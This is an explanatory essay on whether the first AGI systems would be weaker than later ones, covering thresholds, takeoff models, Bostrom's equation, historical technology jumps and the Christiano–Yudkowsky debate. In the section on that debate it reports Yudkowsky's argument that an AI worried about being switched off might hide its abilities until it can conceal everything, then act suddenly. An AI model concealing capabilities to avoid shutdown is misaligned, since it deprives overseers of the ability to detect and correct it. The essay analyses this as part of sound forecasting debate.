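# Whether the first AGI systems will be weaker than later ones, and what "pre-AGI" and "post-AGI" mean

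## What the question asks, and what the words mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. These are tasks people do with their minds, such as planning a trip, writing software or learning a new subject, and they exclude physical tasks such as folding laundry. Mark Gubrud used the term in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) for AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain and can be used wherever industrial or military work would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently came up with the term in the early 2000s, when the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was asking friends for a book title, as Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*.

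Every definition of AGI sets a threshold, the level of capability at which a system starts to count as AGI under that definition. The frontier consists of the most capable systems that exist at a given time, released or not. Superintelligence is above the AGI threshold. It means AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks or, in philosopher Nick Bostrom's older wording (1997), an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

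People usually picture AGI as a line that some system will be the first to cross. The question is whether that system has to be weaker than the ones that come after it. Early aeroplanes and telephones were worse than later ones, but that doesn't settle the question for AGI. "The first AGI will be weaker than later ones" can mean at least three things, which need very different amounts of evidence, and the answer also depends a good deal on where the line is drawn.

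### Where the line sits

Most definitions set the threshold by comparison with people, and people vary. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" cannot serve as a theoretical definition, because individuals differ in culture, schooling and access to tools, and because even a typical person is good mainly at the tasks that happen to arise in human surroundings and fails at large sums that any computer can do easily. This argument seems right if one wants a mathematical property. It matters less for a practical yardstick, because one can choose a comparison group and keep to it.

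Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) make such a choice in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They propose giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to an AI system and a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would then calculate what share of the sample the system beats in each of ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. One possible threshold is beating the median person in all ten. Another, much higher, is reaching the 99th percentile in all ten, and a system could reach the first threshold years before the second.

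AGI also has to be compared with a fixed group of people. Better AI tools make people more capable, so a threshold defined by what people can currently do would keep rising as AI improved. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study of what might follow AGI, deals with this by setting the threshold at roughly the median performance of today's individuals.

Other sources define AGI differently. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, starts from the common definition but adopts a stricter one: AI that can do almost all non-physical work as well as an expert, including projects that take months. OpenAI's 2018 charter reserves the term for "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most of the work that has economic value. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) reserves "full" AGI for systems that perform essentially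 all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) goes furthest, arguing that people have only some of the abilities a true AGI would have, so AGI and superintelligence are the same thing.

The lower of these thresholds can be far below superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence, at a minimum, to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and to finish perhaps ten times sooner. A system that only matched human experts across a broad set of tasks would fall between their thresholds for AGI and superintelligence. A Google DeepMind framework from 2023 divides this range into levels.

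### Three claims in one sentence

The low-entry claim is that the first AGI will be near the bottom of the AGI range, which includes every system at or above the threshold. If progress is smooth, this is true almost by definition, because AI that advances in small steps cannot be far past the threshold when it first crosses it.

The rising-frontier claim is that the best systems after the first AGI arrives will be stronger than that first AGI. No definition of AGI can guarantee this, because progress might stop a month after it arrives. The only way to find out is to look at the systems people build later.

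The all-round claim is that every later version is stronger than the first AGI in every respect. It covers cheap and small versions, and each separate skill, so a single exception refutes it.

People easily confuse these claims, but one can be true while another is false. If a breakthrough takes a laboratory from well below the human level to far above it in one step, low entry is false, but the frontier may still rise for decades. If progress barely passes the human level and then stops, low entry is true, but no stronger system follows. The all-round claim implies a rising frontier if there are any later versions, but the frontier can rise even if any number of later products are disappointing.

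### A model with one number

We can treat capability as a single number for the moment. Let x(t) be the highest level that any system has reached by time t, and let θ be the AGI threshold. The first crossing time T is the earliest t at which x(t) ≥ θ. The overshoot, x(T) − θ, is how far the first AGI exceeds the threshold.

If x(t) rose continuously, x(T) would equal θ exactly and the overshoot would be zero. But real systems arrive in steps. If a is the best level before the crossing and b is the level of the system that crosses, then a < θ ≤ b, so the overshoot b − θ is smaller than b − a, the size of that step. To show that the overshoot is small, we only need a reason to think the step is small, not a forecast about AI.

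In an invented example, capability grows 40% a year through four releases, each 8.8% more capable than the last (1.088⁴ ≈ 1.4), and the threshold for AGI is a score of 100. The last release below the threshold scores less than 100, so the first AGI scores less than 108.8. It scores about 107.7 if the previous release scored 99, and about 100.1 if the previous release scored 92. Two years later, the best available system is 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96 times as capable as the first AGI, which therefore has about half the capability of the best system.

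General capability has no natural unit, so a figure such as "40% a year" depends on the scale chosen. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, the product of gains from better chips, larger spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. On that scale, four equal steps a year would be 78% each, and the frontier would be 100 times as high after two years, though the systems might be the same ones described by the 40% figure. The order of the systems doesn't depend on the scale, and the first AGI is less than one step above the line on any of them.

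So the low-entry claim depends on the size of the step, and there are several ways to get a big one. One is secrecy. In the example, a developer that keeps its models in-house for a year shows the public a single step of 40%, and the first AGI that outsiders meet may be much more capable than the first one that existed. Developers do have in-house models. When OpenAI (2025) described its revised agreement with Microsoft, it listed a separate category for models "intended for internal deployment or research only".

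More dramatically, AI could take over the research that produces its successors. Genewein and colleagues allow that this could in principle make growth faster than exponential. They also expect experiments, energy and money to slow growth at some point, but say nobody knows where. If growth speeds up before AGI arrives, the last step before it could be much larger than the ones people are used to.

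OpenAI has favoured the view that AI advances in small steps. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from 2023, placed the first AGI on a continuum of intelligence. Two years later, *How we think about safety and alignment* said that the company had once seen AGI as a discontinuous moment but now saw it as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". This is a company's judgment about its own field, and it is in some tension with an essay OpenAI published in 2026, which forecasts "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" in the next few years. A series of systems can be continuous, in the sense that each has a recognisable predecessor, and still advance in steps large enough to make the bound on overshoot nearly worthless.

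### Why the record cannot fall and a release can

Because x(t) is the best level reached so far, it can rise but never fall, like a world record. Suppose four successive releases score 100, 109, 104 and 118. The third is worse than the second, perhaps because the company wanted a cheaper model or because a change in training went wrong. x(t) still goes from 100 to 109, stays at 109, and then rises to 118.

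This gives the rising-frontier claim half of what it needs for free. The best level after T can never be lower than the first AGI's. But "never lower" is weaker than "higher", and a record can stand for ever. (Access can also shrink. A company that withdraws its best model leaves the record intact and its customers worse off.)

The case for expecting AI to keep improving after the first AGI rests partly on extrapolation. OpenAI said in 2023 that progress would likely continue past that point, possibly at the past decade's pace for a long time. Companies that sell AI have an interest in that forecast. Genewein and colleagues, who also work for such a company, rely less on trends. They argue that software can run faster on better hardware, hold far more in working memory than a person, share experience between copies in bulk, and copy itself along with everything it has learned. These advantages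 all grow with computing power. Machine capability may well have a ceiling, but there is no particular reason to expect it just above the level of a median human.

Genewein and colleagues write that a plateau near human intelligence is unlikely, at least when one considers collectives of AI systems. A thousand copies of the first AGI working together might outperform a single copy at many jobs without any copy being more intelligent than the original. Whether that counts as a stronger frontier depends on whether one compares models or whole working systems. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't establish when stronger systems would arrive, and Genewein and colleagues think it possible that current methods will reach their limits by the end of the decade.

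### Two skills instead of one

A single number doesn't show that skills can improve at different rates. Suppose a definition of AGI requires a score of 100 on each of two skills, and both start at 50. One grows 40% a year and the other 10%. The faster skill reaches 100 after 2.1 years, but the slower one takes 7.3 years, so the first system to meet the definition scores about 578 on the faster skill.

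The first system to qualify exactly matches the human level in one skill and exceeds it almost sixfold in the other. Low entry still holds in a sense, since the system only just satisfies the definition, but nobody who used it would call it weak.

The rule for combining the skills matters as much as the growth rates. With the same two curves, different rules give very different first AGIs:

| Rule for counting as AGI | First met after | Fast skill | Slow skill |
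|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two reaches 100 | 2.9 years | 134 | 66 |
| Both reach 100 | 7.3 years | 578 | 100 |
| Both reach 200 | 14.5 years | about 6,670 | 200 |

Averaging lets strength in one area offset weakness in another, so the first system to pass may be plainly worse than people at something important. The rule gives odd results at the extreme, when performance is averaged across all possible problems, a measure that goes back to Legg. *Human ≠ AGI* finds that present-day AI may already be smarter than any human by this measure, a result the paper calls somewhat controversial.

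Much of the recent work on measurement leans instead towards judging a system by its weakest skill. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a significant weakness in any of their ten faculties to fail at some real-world tasks that most people manage. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which also divides cognition into ten areas, compares an artificial mind to an engine held back by its weakest components. Anyone who adopts this rule should expect the first AGI to be much better at some skills than at others. Genewein and colleagues expect this because they consider current models already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. They conclude that the first AGI "will already be superhuman on many tasks".

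Gubrud argued in 1997 that a machine that only reproduced human reasoning would still work without tiring, have direct access to databases and calculators, and be copyable without twenty years of schooling each time. "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability," he wrote. He expected AI to develop through unfamiliar forms that bypass human equivalence.

*Human ≠ AGI* reaches a more radical conclusion. It argues that if AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, the old debate about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it, "resolves to hard takeoff, from definitions". In one sense that is trivially correct, since no time can pass between reaching AGI and reaching superintelligence if both words refer to the same level. But raising the bar for AGI from 100 to 200 in the example (see the last row of the table)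 doesn't change either growth curve, so no machine improves any faster. It moves the label from a system in year 7 to a system in year 14, and the long climb that used to come after AGI now comes before it.

The figure of 578 is not very reliable either, because it assumes that the slow skill stays slow for seven years even though everyone can see it is holding the system back. If developers turn to that skill after year 3 and get it growing at 40% too, the first AGI arrives after 4.2 years, with the fast skill at about 206. How superhuman the first AGI will be in its best areas therefore depends on whether weak skills catch up once people work on them, which is an empirical question.

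The all-round claim looks very demanding when it covers several skills. If a new version has just a 2% chance of getting worse at each of fifty skills, independently of the others, the chance that it gets worse at none is 0.98 to the fiftieth power, or about 36%. Most new versions would therefore be worse at something, even if each were a large advance overall. Under the strict rule, a successor that fell from 100 to 98 on its weakest skill would not even count as AGI, however much better it was at everything else.

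Someone who states a threshold for AGI and a rule for combining skills gets a definite T, and can ask what comes after it. When the word is used vaguely, there is more reason to conclude, as some writers do, that there is no line worth talking about. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that because different capabilities will arrive at different times, "there is no clear finish line", and that policy should instead track a few dangerous abilities: advanced cyberattack, expert virology and fully autonomous AI research. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time. In the two-skill example, the first skill reaches 100 five years before the second. During those years, one person can say that AGI has come and another that it has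 not, without disagreeing about any fact.

### "Pre-AGI" and "post-AGI"

These two adjectives attach to three different kinds of thing.

The terms "pre-AGI" and "post-AGI" can describe a system. A system is pre-AGI if it falls below the AGI threshold, and it stays pre-AGI however long it remains in use. METR uses "pre-AGI systems" in this sense when it says that such systems might automate much of AI research and warns that they could pose the dangers of AGI to a lesser degree.

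"Pre-AGI" and "post-AGI" can also describe periods in the world. Genewein and colleagues write of AI development in a "post-AGI world", and OpenAI's 2025 statement on safety predicts that the post-AGI world will probably differ more from today's than today's does from the 1500s. The simplest reading starts this period at T, when one machine exists, possibly in a locked laboratory, but the changes that people have in mind would take longer. jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on how the term has shifted, imagines that a company declares success, people argue over whether it counts, and the outside world looks much as it did the day before. Genewein and colleagues also doubt that there will be one great step, and think a series of transformations is a better description. Someone who speaks of life after AGI may mean any date from the first crossing to the end of that series.

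A pre-AGI system can exist in the post-AGI period. For example, three years after the first system crosses the AGI threshold, a company may well sell a small, cheap model that falls below it.

In a contract, "pre-AGI" and "post-AGI" can mark a legal status that changes when an agreed procedure is complete. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the best-known case to 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Under the version that OpenAI announced in October 2025, Microsoft's rights extended to "models post-AGI", and AGI would arrive for certain purposes of the agreement once OpenAI had declared it and a panel of independent experts had confirmed the declaration. If OpenAI chose not to declare AGI, the status would stay the same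 even if a machine outperformed every human. Willison also cites press reports of an earlier test based on the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits. A popular system might have passed that test while failing at tasks any adult can do. Microsoft (2026) later announced an amended agreement under which OpenAI's payments to it run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the clause.

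## 1965 to 2021: whether the first AGI would arrive by a jump

The low-entry claim depends on the size of the last step before AGI, and the argument about that step is older than the term AGI. In 1959 the British statistician I. J. Good wrote that a good enough machine, "say at a cost of $100,000,000", could work on designing a better one. He also guessed that no mechanical brain would be much use until it was close to a critical size, in which case the world would pass very quickly from having no good machines to having many superb ones. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) quote both remarks in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from AGI.

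*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) contains Good's best-known version of the argument. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design another better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* reproduces the passage.

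Good's machine would now be called a superintelligence, and it is well past the AGI threshold before the explosion begins. His 1965 argument is therefore about the rising frontier. The first machine of its kind is also the weakest, because it builds the others. The 1959 remark counts against low entry, because if machines are useless until they near a critical size, the first one anybody notices may already be very good.

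Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that an intelligence explosion could begin with a machine that was not yet smarter than any human. This "seed AI" would only need to understand its own design well enough to improve it, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next. He also argued that human intelligence spans a narrow range. A dull person and Einstein have nearly the same brain, so they would be very close together on a scale that included mice and superintelligences, although people usually picture them at opposite ends. A machine moving along that scale at any decent speed would cross the whole human range quickly.

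*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on a later round of this dispute, gives a toy example in which a machine's effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. For years only specialists notice the progress. Then the IQ rises from about 73 in year six to about 219 in year seven. If the AGI threshold is 100 and one new system appears each year, the first AGI scores more than twice the threshold and its successor scores about 656 a year later, even though the rate of progress never changed.

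On this view, the first AGI is weaker than its successors, but only briefly. The view assumes that machines will cross the supposedly tiny range of human ability quickly, but chess programs took about thirty years to get from ordinary amateur play to beating the world champion in 1997.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom tried to pin the speed down in *Superintelligence* (2014). In that book's model, the rate at which a system's intelligence I improves equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance:

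dI/dt = O / R

Optimization power, O, is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance, R, is the system's resistance to improvement, so R is high when a lot of good work produces little progress. Bostrom's equation is close to a definition, and he offers no unit for intelligence. Whether it implies a jump depends on what one assumes about O and R.

Suppose the system does all the work on itself, so that O is proportional to I. The kind of growth then depends on what happens to recalcitrance as the system gets better. In these invented cases each system starts at level 1 and at first improves by 0.4 a year:

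| Recalcitrance as I rises | Growth | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 2.4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to I | Linear | 1.40 | 1.80 | 1.96 |
| Stays constant | Exponential | 1.49 | 2.23 | 2.61 |
| Falls in proportion to 1/I | Hyperbolic | 1.67 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The last row follows I = 1/(1 − 0.4t), which reaches infinity after two and a half years. No real machine will do that, so limits on chips or energy, or the slowness of experiments, would have to interrupt the curve first. The row illustrates "faster than exponential" growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

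None of these curves contains a jump, but finished systems still arrive in steps. If a developer finishes a system every three months, each system on the exponential curve is about 10% above the previous one. On the hyperbolic curve, the system finished in month 24 is at 5 and the next, in month 27, is at 10. If the threshold is 6, the developer's first AGI on that curve exceeds it by two-thirds.

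Bostrom also names a "crossover" point, after which most of the optimization power comes from the system. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, recursive self-improvement takes hold from there, since smarter machines can improve themselves more than less smart ones. On its own, though, the crossover need not speed up progress much. Suppose human researchers always supply nine units of effort, the system starts by supplying one, and recalcitrance is constant. At the crossover the system also supplies nine, which raises the total from ten to eighteen. The system then gains 1.8 times as much per month as it did at the start, but its monthly percentage growth is only a fifth of what it was.

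A fast takeoff therefore also needs either falling recalcitrance or outside effort that increases as results improve. Bostrom expected both. He thought a takeoff lasting minutes to a few years was more likely than one lasting decades, though he didn't rule out the slower one. One of his reasons for expecting low recalcitrance was that computers might already be far more powerful than necessary when the right software arrived. Another was that a machine that had learned to read could absorb whole libraries. A developer can get each of these gains only once, and companies that train on much of the internet with as many chips as they can buy have presumably already gotten a large part of them.

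Economists have a version of recalcitrance that they can try to measure. In the growth model that Shah and colleagues use, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, so doubling the efficiency of AI software also doubles the research effort. This speeds up progress by a factor of 2^λ, where λ measures how much added effort helps. But ideas also get harder to find, which slows progress by a factor of 2^β. If λ is larger than β, each doubling comes sooner than the last and growth is hyperbolic.

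An explosion on fixed hardware requires the ratio r = λ/β to be above 1. The estimate for computer chess, which has the best data, is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. In computer vision and a few other fields, the median estimate is above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model ignores the computing power that experiments use up, which makes it too optimistic. It also assumes fixed hardware, which makes it too pessimistic, because the stock of computers would grow. These estimates don't settle whether software improvements alone could cause an explosion. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 are more direct and measure how fast AI development is now accelerating.

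### A slightly worse machine first

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated this publicly with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Hanson expected AI to arrive as farming and industry did, with many people improving many technologies over decades. Gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways, and nobody can name the day industrialisation happened. Yudkowsky expected the decisive period to last between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

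Hanson also thought that the first human-level AIs would be uploaded copies of human brains, which looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced so much faster than brain scanning. But his general point doesn't depend on that prediction. If ability comes from many parts that many groups make separately, one team's breakthrough doesn't increase overall ability very much.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the gradual view its most influential statement. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because that is easier, and that the slightly worse one would affect the world almost as much. Christiano also argued that if a project costing some large sum could produce an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier half that sum would have bought one able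 to transform it. The earlier project would have been worth funding because it would have brought in half a year of enormous profits.

By Christiano's test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now takes about 25 years to double, which is growth of just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years would take about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be much faster than current growth. Christiano argued that a slow takeoff implies bigger effects from AI before superintelligence arrives, because weaker systems would already be transforming the world. He expected a slow takeoff but gave a fast one about one chance in three.

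The first premise directly supports low entry. If a slightly worse system precedes every very capable one, the last system below the AGI threshold is close to the first one above it. This premise has no bearing on how much better later systems will be. The second premise is about influence in the world, and one can reject it while accepting the first, as Yudkowsky roughly did later.

### How often technologies jump

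Christiano's first premise is partly a claim about history, and the research group AI Impacts has checked it. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. The researchers started with inventions that they or others suspected of causing a jump. For each, they looked for a measurable quantity with historical data, such as the pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day.

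AI Impacts measured the size of a jump in years. Suppose the best figure five years ago was 600 units, progress had been running at two units a year, and a new invention reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump of more than ten years substantial and one of at least 100 years large. It called a jump robust if, in the researchers' judgment, the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be an obvious departure from it.

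Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one substantial jump. There were 88 such jumps in all, 39 of them large, but only 14 were both large and robust, and these fell in 12 trends, or 32%. Ten events caused the 14 jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes them one by one:

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
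| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
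| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy for a given weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

The researchers looked for trends that might contain jumps, so these figures are at best a loose upper limit for technology in general. The figures also depend on which curve one extends. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, and the warship data were closer to a hyperbola.

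Large, robust jumps occurred in about 0.1% of years per trend, but they accounted for 14% of progress on average. The second figure matters more here because the AGI threshold is a level of capability. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere along a trend like these, there is roughly a one-in-seven chance that a large jump carries the first AGI over it. The chance should be lower for a less hand-picked set of trends. This calculation is crude, but a one-in-seven chance is too high to dismiss. It is less than half the probability Christiano gave to a fast takeoff.

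AI Impacts looked at only two trends in AI, and neither contained a jump of more than ten years. The rating of the best chess program rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point in 2008, four years ahead of the trend, stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and set off the boom in deep learning, was only a few years ahead of the trend, though there were only two years of earlier results for comparison.

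Transatlantic flight is the most instructive case in the table. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, in 1903, had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, which the fastest ocean liners didn't reach until 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have put the transatlantic speed record about six years ahead of the trend, too little to count as a jump. But it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes' speed and range then increased steadily, but this didn't affect the record until 1919, when one flew the roughly 1,600 miles across at about four times the speed of the best liner.

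Intercontinental missiles also brought a jump in speed, and slower early versions were even less feasible. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can cross the Atlantic only if it travels at around 7,000 knots. Anyone following rocketry could have predicted that jump.

The same thing can happen with AGI if the definition requires every skill to reach the human level, as in the earlier example with two skills. People who track each skill separately would be much less surprised than people who only ask whether AGI has arrived.

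Fifteen of the study's 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them a change coincided with a discontinuity. Before YBa₂Cu₃O₇, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. If that pattern holds for AI (Grace describes it as a quick observation that needs checking), a first AGI that arrived by a jump would probably fall behind its successors soon. There are exceptions. Egyptian builders surpassed the height of Djoser's pyramid four times within about a century, but then nobody built anything taller than their tallest pyramid for nearly four thousand years. Apparently nobody built a ship bigger than the *Great Eastern* for forty years.

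### Chimpanzees, reactors and a missing ingredient

Yudkowsky responded to Christiano's essay line by line in September 2021, in an exchange published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He granted that every breakthrough has some precursor if one looks hard enough, but argued that a precursor with 95% of the ideas may have far less than 95% of the effect. He wrote that no cryptocurrency the year before Bitcoin had most of the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions, and that chimpanzees have nearly all of our brain design but have not gotten a tenth of the way to the Moon.

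The chimpanzee is the hardest case for the gradual view. Chimpanzees have about four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys and are somewhat cleverer. Humans have about four times as many neurons as chimpanzees, and they developed mathematics and nuclear weapons. About seven million years separate chimpanzees from humans, with intermediate species such as *Homo erectus*. But *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* scales 500 million years of animal evolution down to the history of AI since 1955, a comparison it calls forced, and on that scale the seven million years become about one year.

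Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for skill at technology, so a small change could unlock a large ability that had never been worth having before. People who build AI do want it to be useful, he said, and they will take any easy change that makes it ten times more useful as soon as it is available. Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees are useless because they aren't general. He argued that we can't predict what the curve will look like when people aim at generality from knowing that evolution selected for other things.

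Christiano has the stronger argument about how often such changes happen, since one species that nobody was trying to build is poor evidence for how often engineers will be surprised. But the example does show that such a change can happen. If general intelligence needs an ingredient that nobody has thought of, developers can't add it, however eager they are to make easy improvements. Yudkowsky's examples of a late ingredient include the Wright brothers' work on stability and the Go program AlphaGo, which contained little new AI technology but still broke the trend in playing strength. Christiano had asked why AGI would depend on such an ingredient when AI had so far depended rather little on single insights.

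The later someone finds a missing ingredient for AGI, the less likely the first AGI is to be weak. A system built with that ingredient in 1970 would have run on a 1970 computer and been feeble. Today, the first system to include it could have a whole data centre from its first day.

Christiano had argued that if generality is so valuable, designers will accept slower and more expensive systems to get it early, so the first general machines will be worse than people in other ways. Yudkowsky called this "very plausibly true", and said he mostly expected AGI to come before anyone tried to build something as complicated as a chimpanzee. But he denied that the weak version would last, because once the project had an exciting result, somebody would give it a hundred times the computing power. Both positions therefore allow for a weak first AGI, and the two men disagreed about whether it would last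 for years or days.

Christiano also expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied with an analogy to a nuclear reactor. If each neutron causes on average 0.999 further neutrons, the reaction dies out, and if it causes 1.001, the reaction grows. After 10,000 generations, the first reaction has shrunk by a factor of about 22,000 and the second has grown by about the same factor, although the averages differ by only 0.2%.

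This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks smooth causes must have smooth effects, but it works less well as an argument that there will be no weak first version. At a multiplication factor of 1.001, the reaction needs almost 700 generations to double. That takes very little time in a reactor, where a generation lasts a fraction of a second, but a generation of AI research lasts as long as its training runs and experiments.

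Yudkowsky raised a separate objection to Christiano's economic test. He mainly expected growth to stay near 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone, because he thought regulation would keep useful but imperfect systems off the market and a system clever enough to worry about being switched off might hide its abilities. He argued that a system that can conceal 95% of what it does has reason to do nothing suspicious, but gains a reason to act once it can conceal everything. Capability could then rise smoothly while behaviour changed all at once. If so, world output is a poor measure of whether a weaker AGI came first, because one could exist without measurably affecting output.

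The exchange did produce a bet, and Christiano set out its terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He thought there was less than an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky thought the chance was more than 16%. Christiano wrote that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

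This is weak evidence of a jump. Christiano had warned beforehand that the bet had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because so few people had been working on theorem proving. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. Progress was faster than Christiano expected, but Yudkowsky would have won the bet whether that progress was fast and smooth or came in a sudden jump.

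### DeepMind's "approximate continuity"

By 2025 the gradual view had become a planning assumption at a large AI company. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capability will rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. They define AGI more strictly than most, as a system that performs at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

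They accept some surprises, provided these are rare, affect only a narrow skill, and don't take a model from hopeless to reliable at a task in a single step. They make no assumption about calendar time. If AI becomes as good as experts at machine-learning research, they see a significant chance of a large jump when progress is measured in months. Progress would still be continuous by their definition, because the amount of research effort would have jumped too.

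Shah and colleagues base part of their case on the historical record that AI Impacts compiled and on an explanation for it. When thousands of researchers pursue one goal, their work splits into many streams. If success needs all of the streams, a breakthrough in one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the streams can replace one another, their ups and downs average out. This is Hanson's argument about many parts, and it seems right for a field that already knows what its parts are. It wouldn't apply if the field were missing an ingredient, and Shah and colleagues accept that a big enough change of approach would force them to rethink the plan.

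The rest comes from language models, whose scores on broad collections of tests are fairly predictable from computing power. In one study they cite, extrapolating across a tenfold increase in training compute gave errors of up to 20 percentage points. Another predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of that model's compute. A third found that a single underlying factor, something like general competence, rose smoothly with compute across a 100,000-fold range.

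Performance on individual tasks improves less smoothly. Researchers call an ability "emergent" when small models lack it and large ones have it. Shah and colleagues looked for cases in which accuracy rose from chance to more than 90% in one step of scaling, and found only a few. They name GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems and GPT-4 on a test called Hindsight Neglect, both with about a tenfold increase in training compute.

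Some of the apparent jumps come from how tests are scored. Suppose a test gives credit for a ten-part answer only if every part is right. A model that gets each part right 70% of the time scores about 3%, at 90% it scores 35%, and at 99% it scores 90%. The score shoots up even though the underlying skill has improved steadily. Scoring each part separately makes the jump disappear, but Shah and colleagues concede that people often care about the whole answer. A definition of AGI that requires a system to finish projects lasting months is an all-or-nothing test with thousands of parts, so even very smooth progress could take a system abruptly from failing to passing.

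The evidence suggests that a leap from today's chatbots to superintelligence in a single training run is unlikely. It is much weaker on how far a model might ordinarily exceed expectations. An error of 20 points means that a model expected to score 60 on a broad test might score 80. Shah and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase takes around twenty months. If automated research raised the inputs tenfold in one month, the next system would be a very large step up from the last, even if the trend between inputs and performance held perfectly.

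They find threshold effects the most compelling argument for future jumps. For example, reasoning might at some point become coherent enough to unlock many abilities at once. But they reply that thresholds are common in other technologies and jumps are still rare, so crossing a threshold probably makes little difference. This conclusion is too quick, because several of the biggest jumps in the AI Impacts table came from thresholds, including nuclear weapons, missiles and transatlantic flight. The low overall rate of jumps does little to show whether AGI would be another such case.

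Their own example of step-by-step reasoning is better. Asking a language model to reason step by step before answering helps only in models above a certain size. But the better of the two scores, with and without reasoning, rises smoothly with model size, because the threshold is just the point where reasoning overtakes answering directly. People could use step-by-step reasoning while it was still worse than the alternative, whereas nobody could cross the Atlantic by aeroplane until aeroplanes were already far better than ships. So for AGI, it matters whether the crucial method will be usable while it is still bad. Most methods in AI so far have been, which is some evidence for a weak first version.

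Shah and colleagues mention that a jump could also happen without a new model. Someone outside the company might suddenly make an existing system much more capable by finding a new way to prompt it or connect it to tools. The first AGI could then be a system that people had been using for months, and many of them would have it at once.

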